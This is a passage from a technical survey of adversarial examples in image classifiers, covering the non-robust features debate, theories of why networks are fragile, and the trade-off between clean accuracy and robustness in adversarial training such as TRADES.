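The networks in the last two rows were trained with the same settings, including data augmentation, and differed only in their training images, yet only one was partly robust. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps and using a second kind of attack barely changed the result for a version built from random noise, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the robustness.

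Training on these images doesn't remove the need for adversarial training, because building them requires a network that is already robust. It also recovers less than a third of that network's robust accuracy at the larger perturbation budget.

#### Training on images that look mislabelled

The second experiment keeps the non-robust features and makes the visible ones useless or misleading:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
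2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer".
3. Run PGD for 100 steps, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network predicts the chosen class.
4. Label the altered image with that class.
5. Train a new network only on these images, and test it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

To a person, every picture in the new training set has the wrong label, except for the few whose randomly chosen label happens to be right. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish.

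| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more surprising. The new network saw thousands of visible cats labelled "deer", so if it had learned what cats look like, it would call the cats in the test set deer. Instead, it classified 43.7% of test images correctly and gave the next class for only 16.2%. When the researchers computed the perturbations on a robust network, the result reversed, with 5.8% of test images classified correctly and 65.5% given the next class. The perturbations from the ordinary network must have contained patterns that help to recognise deer in unaltered images.

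These patterns may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. The designs that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50.

### The published replies

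The journal *Distill* published several responses in August 2019, and three of them bear directly on the second experiment.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) argued that some of the accuracy with random labels comes from visible features. A random label has no relation to the picture, so even a slight push towards the target class creates a slight correlation between the label and that class's visible features. A linear classifier that Goh trained on ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-label images but only 6.81%, below chance, from the next-class images. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak could account for a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison suggests. The next-class result is therefore more reliable.

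Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the training set. Wallace then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images whose new labels were wrong, and it reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace interprets this as the wrong labels leaking information about the network that produced them. But a half-trained network may label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often have green backgrounds, and a network that learns from that mistake learns something true about pictures of frogs. So the experiment shows that this kind of learning doesn't require perturbations, but it doesn't show that perturbations contain nothing useful.

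*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) makes the most important objection. Nakkiran changed PGD so that each step pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten other networks on the correct class. The attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but only 0.8% of the examples fooled a freshly trained network into the same wrong class, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on the new examples, with next-class labels, scored 2.5% on the real test set, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary PGD examples. So many adversarial examples also exploit the quirks of one network and contain no pattern that another network can learn from.

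Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data, based on all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran gave 10% of the images the wrong label and trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images. A change of 0.01 then made it misclassify almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network, so the fragility came from bending the decision boundary around the mislabelled images.

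Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to say all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed only that some do, so networks would still be fragile if every bug were removed. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but the claim is much weaker than the original paper's title.

Later work has tried to describe the two kinds of example more precisely. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that normally occur with larger, recognisable ones, so an attacker can change the small pattern without changing the large one. It reports that adversarial examples made using robust networks transfer better than those made using ordinary ones. Croce and colleagues found the opposite on RobustBench, perhaps because their source networks had much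 stronger adversarial training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't use non-robust features "adversarial bugs" and proposes a measure, based on an ensemble of networks, to distinguish them from examples that do.

### Why flips and crops leave the features predictive

Augmentation discourages a network from using a feature only if the augmentation weakens the link between that feature and the label. Suppose every cat photograph contained faint horizontal stripes, with alternate rows of pixels lightened and darkened by 1/255, and every ship photograph contained faint vertical ones. Mirroring an image doesn't change the direction of its stripes, and cropping moves them without removing them. The stripes therefore still predict the label, and a network that learns to detect them does just as well on the augmented images. An attacker can swap one kind of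 stripe for the other by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255.

Even moderate noise wouldn't hide the stripes. Ignoring the rest of the picture, a detector that measures both patterns over the whole image would still identify the right one about 88% of the time under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.5, this would fall to 53%, and a network would have to rely on something larger. This fits the results for noise training, where only strong noise gives much protection. Ilyas and colleagues likewise expect noise to affect non-robust features more than robust ones.

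The second experiment also provides direct evidence that data augmentation did not completely remove the signal in the perturbations. The CIFAR-10 run with random labels used augmentation, so the new network saw randomly transformed versions of the perturbed images. It still learned enough from them to score 63.3%, although some of that came from the leak that Goh described.

### The bias of gradient training

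A network may not need to rely on the useful but fragile patterns in its training data. Yet two theorems suggest that gradient descent tends towards fragile solutions even when robust ones exist.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proved one explanation for this fragility in *Feature Purification* (2020). They assume that each input combines a few of many possible features with some noise, that the label depends on which features are present, and that the network is a two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights. Under these assumptions, ordinary training produces neurons that each respond mainly to the right features but also very slightly to a mixture of all the others. The network is accurate on clean inputs but fails under small perturbations. Adversarial training removes most of the mixture, and the resulting network resists every perturbation of the same size, even if training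 used only a simple one-step attack.

The mixture is harmless on clean inputs because they are sparse. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its main feature and 0.05 on each of 3,071 others. A clean image with nine of the other features, each with a strength of 1 and a random sign, typically shifts the response by about 0.15. An attacker who changes all 3,071 by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts it by about 1.5. Augmentation that turns one natural-looking image into another leaves the input sparse, so training on it does little to remove the mixture. The main weakness of the theorem is its model of the data, since photographs aren't known to be sparse combinations of this kind.

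Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved the other result in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). Their networks also have two layers and ReLU units, and their training examples are vectors almost at right angles to each other. They study gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network fits its training data, further training moves it towards a solution that separates the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of its weights. They prove that every such solution is fragile to small ℓ2 perturbations, even though a robust two-layer network that fits the same data exists. So a wide margin relative to the weights doesn't guarantee a large distance between the images and the boundary.

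CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, with 3,072 values each, can't all be as close to right angles to each other as this theorem requires. The theorem therefore proves that the training method can produce a fragile network, but not that it does so on photographs. The result is still worrying for augmentation, because if both a robust and a fragile network fit the augmented images, a low training loss gives no reason to expect the robust one.

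Barati and colleagues make a related point with a much simpler model, a degree-30 polynomial that classifies points on a line. When the training points were equally spaced, the polynomial oscillated between them, even with a relatively large number of points. The oscillations subsided when the same number of points were packed more densely towards the ends of the line. The average error can therefore shrink much faster than the worst error, and the placement of extra examples matters as well as their number. They acknowledge that their account does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between different network designs.

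The training method is not solely responsible for this fragility. The networks trained on rebuilt images used ordinary gradient descent, and their robustness depended on which images were used.

### Directions in which images barely vary

The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so their value is zero. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the pixel's value multiplied by an error signal, so it is always zero for the corner pixels, and their weights keep their random starting values unless something else shrinks them. These weights have no effect on normal digits, but an attacker can exploit them by brightening the corners.

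Tanay and Griffin's "boundary tilting" account generalises this. Training images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and a decision boundary can separate the classes well within the sheet yet lie very close to it in the surrounding space. Tanay and Griffin saw this as overfitting, which better regularisation might prevent. Augmentation would then help to the extent that it adds variation in directions where the training images barely vary. Shifting the digits puts ink in some empty pixels, Gaussian noise varies every pixel, and mirroring a digit leaves the corners black.

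Ilyas and colleagues object that adversarial directions cannot be merely leftovers from random starting weights, because in their second experiment a new network learned to recognise real photographs from the perturbations. They offer a different geometric account, using two classes with bell-shaped distributions, in which a direction with little variation can be highly informative.

For example, suppose one measurement averages 1 for cats and −1 for ships, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for ships, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first alone classifies 84.1% of images correctly, and the second alone 97.7%. The most accurate classifier that uses both weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 40. But the average cat is then only 0.125 from the boundary, compared with 1 for a classifier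 that uses the first measurement alone.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training on such data has the same effect as making every direction vary more, so the classifier depends less on directions that vary little. Adding noise can have a similar effect here. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, ten times the natural spread of the second measurement, would lower the weights to about 0.8 and 0.4 if added to both measurements, and increase the distance from 0.125 to 0.94. Crops and flips would help only if they varied the second measurement by a similar amount.

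### Is some fragility unavoidable?

According to another group of arguments, no training method could solve the problem completely. These arguments depend on concentration of measure, the tendency of points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any region that isn't extremely small. If points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, at least half of all points are within about 0.042 of an error, however the errors are arranged. Halving the error rate to 0.5% would raise that distance only to about 0.046. For comparison, two random points are typically 1.41 apart. If photographs were distributed this way, augmentation that only improved accuracy could hardly affect robustness.

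But photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and a bound for one distribution may not hold for another. Ilyas and colleagues point out that reasonably robust classifiers exist, which this argument alone can't explain.

People can still recognise nearly all the images altered to fool a network, so the small changes must leave enough information in the picture to classify it correctly. This doesn't show that human vision would withstand a white-box attack, because the changes were tuned against a network, and nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system to find the worst perturbation for it. It also doesn't show that gradient descent can find a network as robust as human vision.

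### Superposition

A more recent paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), proposes that attackers exploit overlap between the features a network represents. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works well as long as only a few features are active at once. But if 99 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, changing each of them by 0.05 in the right direction changes the reading of the target by about 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same addition of many small effects, but across pixels instead of features.

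The paper tests the idea on small artificial networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. When the features were made sparser, so that fewer were active at a time, the networks represented more features per dimension (greater superposition) and became easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped sharply once, where pairs of features shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions. The experiment controls superposition only indirectly, through sparsity, which could also affect robustness in other ways. The paper argues that any such effect would make the relationship between superposition and vulnerability look weaker than it is.

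*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the evidence from toy models to vision transformers. It finds that correlations and sparsity in the data determine how features overlap, which makes the vulnerabilities predictable. It concludes more cautiously that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but hasn't been shown to be necessary. Both papers use toy models whose features can be controlled closely, which is hard to do with photographs because nobody has a complete list of their features. If superposition is the main cause, flips and crops should help little, because a network still has to fit just as many features into the same number of dimensions.

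### Compatible explanations and a way to test the rest

Most of these accounts describe different parts of the same process. A dataset can contain faint but predictive patterns, often in directions where images vary little. Gradient training can learn these patterns, superposition can make them interfere with one another, and because their small effects add almost linearly, an attacker can exploit them all at once. Nakkiran's examples add a second source of errors that is compatible with this process. The accounts conflict only when they claim that linearity, overfitting or superposition is the sole cause, or that no classifier could do better.

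The rebuilt CIFAR-10 images offer a good test of the superposition account. Ordinary training on one set produces a partly robust network, while training a network with the same design and settings on the other set produces a fragile one. Researchers could estimate how much the features overlap in each network. If the overlap were the same, superposition could not explain the difference in robustness. Less overlap in the robust network would support the superposition account, but researchers would still need to change the overlap without changing the images to show that it caused the difference.

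A useful experiment would be to sort the adversarial examples that still fool networks trained with augmentation methods such as PixMix. Nakkiran's transfer test or the 2026 ensemble measure could estimate how many come from bugs in a single network and how many use patterns shared by other networks. If augmentation mostly removed the bugs, the remaining examples should transfer to other networks more often, and adding more random variety would probably help little.

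## The trade-off with clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean images after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training affects every user, whereas most systems are rarely attacked. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a self-driving car will mostly see regular street signs, so its designer might choose a more accurate network over a more robust one. Researchers disagree about whether better training could remove the loss.

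### Measured losses

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the images and the perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues trained networks on four datasets, with and without adversarial training, and attacked them with 10 steps of PGD, which is a fairly weak test. One of the datasets, SVHN, consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | PGD, ordinary training | PGD, adversarial training |
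|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (larger network) | 0.1 | 99.51% | 99.48% | 86.01% | 98.03% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 95.85% | 91.68% | 2.66% | 54.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.81% | 83.51% | 0.00% | 43.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 93.47% | 90.33% | 7.89% | 82.25% |

The best of the newer robust CIFAR-10 networks lose less clean accuracy than older ones did, but the average loss has not shrunk. The robust networks that Bunzel surveyed averaged about seven points lower clean accuracy than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard. The WideResNet-94-16 on the April 2026 list was only 1.1 points below the ordinary network, but it is much larger and was trained partly on 300 million synthetic images.

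The drop in clean accuracy can be much larger on the full ImageNet. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered it by 13.3 points with an ℓ2 budget and by 21.6 points with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, twice the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet.

### A model in which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described a simple classification task in which no training method could avoid the trade-off. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

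- One strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y the other 5%.
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

With d = 3,072, η is about 0.054, so the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 52% of the time. But the average of all the weak features still has mean ηy, and its standard deviation is only 1/√d. A classifier that answers with the sign of this average is therefore right with probability

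$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta}{1/\sqrt d}\right) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%$$

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, about 0.11 here, can shift every weak feature by 2η against the label. Their average then has mean −ηy, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on that average falls to Φ(−3), or about 0.1%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.11 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

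No classifier can have both 99.9% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy on this data. An attack on an input of class +1 makes its weak features look exactly like those of class −1, but usually leaves its strong feature at +1. The attacked input then looks the same as an unaltered input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. These misleading inputs make up 5% of the unaltered data, but their lookalikes make up 95% of the attacked data. Giving up one point of clean accuracy can therefore add at most 19 points of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

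They also prove, under slightly different conditions (η of at least 4/√d), that an ordinarily trained linear classifier ends up with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces one that scores 95% on both. Random noise would not have the same effect as adversarial training. If training moved each weak feature up or down by 2η at random, the average of these features would still be right 99.9% of the time, so the classifier would keep using them.

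Tsipras and colleagues compared the model with linear classifiers of MNIST digits. The ordinarily trained classifier gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they restricted the input to well-correlated pixels. As they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

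*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern among 18 ordinary ImageNet networks: smaller perturbations were enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ distance to an adversarial example is about 0.046 for a network with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%. The networks also differed in many other ways, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the MNIST experiment.

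### TRADES

TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start by splitting the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. In Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the natural error was 12.7% and the boundary error, as measured by PGD, was 41.5%. Most of the robust error was therefore on images the network classified correctly without an attack.

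TRADES has a separate term in its loss for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\, J(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\delta_i\in\Delta} D\big(p_\theta(x_i),\, p_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x, and D measures how much two such lists differ. Implementations use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lists are identical. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term penalises the network if an attacker can change its output, whether or not the original output was correct.

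The attack also differs slightly from Mądry and colleagues' version, because PGD here maximizes the difference between the model's outputs on the changed and clean images, rather than the loss on the true label. This difference is zero at the clean image, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero. The training program therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise before the first step so that PGD has a gradient to follow.

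The weight 1/λ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. As it approaches zero, TRADES becomes ordinary training. If it is very large, the best solution is a network that gives almost the same output for every image. An attacker can't change that output, but the network is useless as a classifier. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, and on a small MNIST network, with a budget of 0.1. They measured robust accuracy with PGD.

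| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

As the weight grows, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0.

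Earlier work lost more clean accuracy than necessary. With a weight of 1, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Increasing the weight to 6 reduced clean accuracy to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy to 56.61%. Natural error rose by 3.7 points, and boundary error fell by 11.2 points.

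The second term does not use the label, so it can be computed on unlabelled photographs. But if the network mistakes a clean image of a cat for a dog, the term encourages it to call the attacked versions dogs as well. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this weakness and how MART, a later method, treats misclassified images differently. *THAT* (2021) reports another problem on datasets with many classes, where classes with almost no chance of being right account for most of the penalty.

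### How far apart the classes are

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the trade-off is unavoidable. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every unperturbed point correctly has a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

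In this example, the attacker can move an input into a region where the other label is correct. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the attacker can make an input statistically identical to one from the other class. Neither example fits the usual assumption about images, that every change the attacker is allowed to make preserves the correct label. If photographs of different classes are far enough apart, these examples do not show that robustness must reduce accuracy on photographs.

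Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest was 0.212, or about 54/255. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.220. An attack with a budget of 0.031 could make two images identical only if they were within 0.062 of each other. The classes in MNIST, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet were also far enough apart to prevent this, once the researchers had set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

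They then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever all the classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier picks the class with the possible image nearest to the input. If an attacker changes an image of a cat by less than r, the result is still less than r from the original and more than r from every possible image of another class, so the classifier still labels it a cat. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes.

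The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on new photographs. Its classifier requires every possible cat image, whereas a training program has only a few thousand examples. A new photograph of a cat may be at least 0.22 from every training image of a dog and even further from every training image of a cat. The theorem would also hold for classes with no visual pattern, as long as images from different classes were far enough apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness beyond the data. They also built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but left open how to train such networks with existing methods.

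Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a related conclusion for two classes and very flexible classifiers. They measure how far apart a robust classifier and the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, are in the space of inputs. This distance is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough, and otherwise at most proportional to √ε. Their "geometric accuracy" differs from the share of test images classified correctly, because a small shift in the boundary could change many labels if many photographs lie near it.

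### Training accuracy and limited data

Yang and colleagues' training results are better evidence than the distances. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% under PGD attack, so it was both accurate and robust on images it had seen. Both abilities generalized poorly to test images, where it scored 83.51% on clean images and 43.51% under attack. Its clean accuracy fell 16.3 points from training to test images, compared with 6.2 for an ordinary network.

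This suggests that methods for improving accuracy on new images should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and accuracy under PGD from 46.63% to 49.01%. The CIFAR-10 network was still more than seven points less accurate on clean images than a network trained in the ordinary way.

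Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues trace part of the loss in clean accuracy to a shortage of training data. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), they study an artificial problem in which the robust solution is a curve shaped like a staircase. A few labelled examples are enough to find a simpler curve that fits the unperturbed points, but learning the staircase takes examples along its whole length. With few examples, the robust curve is less accurate between them than the simpler one, but the gap shrinks as the number of examples grows.

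The extra examples do not need human labels. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses it to label many unlabelled ones, and then trains a robust network on both. The follow-up paper *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training eliminates the trade-off in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, with unlabelled photographs from a larger collection, the method lowered both clean and robust error compared with standard adversarial training, for every size of labelled training set. The unlabelled photographs seem to matter, because a version that Yang and colleagues ran on labelled images alone had at most 85.11% clean accuracy, compared with 93.81% for ordinary training.

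In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, more data seems to have the opposite effect. When they trained on a small part of a dataset, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added more images, ordinary training began to give higher clean accuracy than adversarial training. Both results could hold if the gap opens as a small dataset grows and closes again once the dataset is far larger than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

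With unlimited data, the gap remains in Tsipras and colleagues' model but disappears in the staircase problem. The 1.1-point gap for the network trained with 300 million synthetic images fits the staircase problem better. A fairer test would compare that network with an ordinarily trained one of the same size that had also seen the synthetic images.

No one has shown that the trade-off is necessary for photographs, or trained a network that avoids it at the standard budgets. The criticism of Tsipras and colleagues' model does not refute their narrower claim that today's networks get some of their accuracy from non-robust features and lose it when training stops them from using those features. This holds even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

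### Attempts to narrow the gap in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods train differently on the images that are hardest to defend. Some earlier researchers gave these images more weight, while others attacked them less strongly. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested weaker attacks on CIFAR-10. They picked out training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the training perturbations on these images to 0.8/255 or zero hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weaker perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

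If this result holds more widely, standard adversarial training loses some clean accuracy without gaining robustness in return. Wang and colleagues combine weaker perturbations on the fragile images with a penalty that makes the network's output change more evenly between different attacked versions of a photograph. In their own comparisons, they report a better balance of accuracy and robustness than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones, so an independent test would be useful.

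Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training pushes too hard for stable scores on the images it fails to defend. When they attacked an adversarially trained network, its scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. In an ordinarily trained network given random noise, the scores changed more on the misclassified images. The paper concludes that the adversarially trained network has already learned to keep its scores stable on the failures, and that pushing for more stability there only distorts the decision boundary.

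At least part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. If a network scores "cat" only slightly above "dog", a much smaller change in the scores is enough to reverse the answer than if "cat" is far ahead. Successful attacks could therefore involve smaller changes even if training treated all images equally well. Wang and Liu's remedy, which makes the scores change in proportion to the perturbation, could still work, and they report better results than 12 recent methods.

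Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, try to locate the source of the trade-off instead of removing it. They enlarge each CIFAR-10 image by inserting rows and columns of constant-value pixels, then train a ResNet-18 on the enlarged images with standard training. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%. A PGD attack that could also change the inserted pixels reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Resetting those pixels to their constant value after the attack brought accuracy back up to 88.11%.

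Bai and colleagues conclude that the network becomes more accurate by making its loss very steep along the inserted pixels, which also makes it fragile. The experiment shows that the attack relied mostly on those pixels. But the network trained on the original images had only 0.07% accuracy under PGD, so there was almost no robustness to lose. The gain in clean accuracy may also have a simpler cause, since the enlarged images are five times as wide and high and the network's first layer processes them at many more positions.

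The attack did not take the reset into account, so the recovery to 88.11% does not measure robustness. An attacker who knew about the reset would leave the inserted pixels alone and change only the original ones. The recovery also depends on the layout. When the images were enlarged to only twice their original width and height, accuracy after the reset was 0.01%. Bai and colleagues present the reset as a diagnostic tool and say they do not claim it is an undefeatable defence.

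### Mixing an ordinary and a robust network

Another option is to take a weighted average of the class probabilities from two networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. This can work because the ordinary network has very high confidence on clean images, while the adversarially trained one often has low confidence when it is wrong.

Suppose the two networks' probabilities are averaged, with a weight of 0.6 on the robust network and 0.4 on the ordinary one. On a clean photograph of a cat, the robust network gives 40% to "cat" and 45% to "dog", and the ordinary network gives 99% to "cat" and 1% to "dog". The average is about 64% for "cat" and 27% for "dog", which corrects the robust network's mistake. Under attack, the ordinary network might give 100% to "dog". If the robust network still gives 90% to "cat" and 5% to "dog", the average is 54% for "cat" and 43% for "dog", and the answer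 is still right. If it gives only 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", the answer changes to "dog".

If the robust network has weight α, the mixture resists any attack that leaves the correct class ahead by more than (1 − α)/α in the robust network's probabilities. For a weight of 0.6, the required lead is 67 percentage points. At weights of one half or less, no lead is large enough to guarantee the right answer. The method therefore depends on the robust network staying confident under attack when it is right. It also requires running both networks on every image. A fair test has to attack the mixture as a whole.

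### Fog and low contrast

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on common corruptions, as it did in Hendrycks and colleagues' ImageNet tests, but the effect varies by corruption. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Dong Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more accurate on noise and many kinds of blur but less accurate on fog and low contrast. Training with Gaussian noise showed the same pattern.

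They explain this through spatial frequency. Fine detail, such as the texture of fur, has a high frequency, while broad areas of light and dark have a low one. Random noise mainly disturbs fine detail, and blur removes it. An adversarially trained network relies less on fine detail, so noise and blur reduce its accuracy less. But it relies more on the broad areas, which fog and low contrast change the most.

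The budget may contribute to the problem with contrast. A network trained at 8/255 learns not to depend on differences in brightness that an attacker could cancel out. For example, an attacker could not cancel out a pattern that makes some pixels 20/255 lighter and others 20/255 darker than their surroundings. If poor contrast reduces these differences to a third of their size, they are less than 7/255, which is small enough to cancel, and the network may ignore the pattern even though an ordinary network could still use it.

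### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

Training on adversarial examples does not always lower clean accuracy. It slightly reduced the errors that Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network made on clean digits. Tsipras and colleagues' results with small training sets suggest that this happens because adversarial examples act like useful extra training images when data are scarce, and a good digit classifier should ignore small pixel changes anyway. They found a weaker effect on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

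The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts did not lower the clean accuracy of an ImageNet network. Training against pixel changes on the same photographs lowers it substantially.

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Cihang Xie and colleagues used pixel attacks to raise clean accuracy on ImageNet above that of ordinary training. They suspected that clean and attacked images interfere with each other in batch normalisation, which relies on batch statistics. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of image but gives each its own normalisation layers, while the two share nearly all the other weights. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images. Because the network is tuned in this way to classify clean images,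 its accuracy is not evidence that a robust network can be equally accurate.

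## Augmentation and generated images within adversarial training

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, raised the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks by changing the augmentation used in adversarial training. They cropped, masked or mixed the images and then ran ten steps of PGD on the results. Their finding is consistent with the experiments on networks trained with augmentation alone, because their training always included an attack.

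Their figures show how much each part contributes. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 has 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. With adversarial training and no augmentation at all, the same design reached 49.74%. Adding random crops raised this to 54.44%, and using CutMix raised it to 57.50%. So the attack was worth about 50 points and the best augmentation about 8 more. (The last three figures come from networks with averaged weights, tested with AutoAttack's main attacks and another strong one.)

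Augmentation has something to add here because adversarial training overfits much more than ordinary training does.

### Robust overfitting

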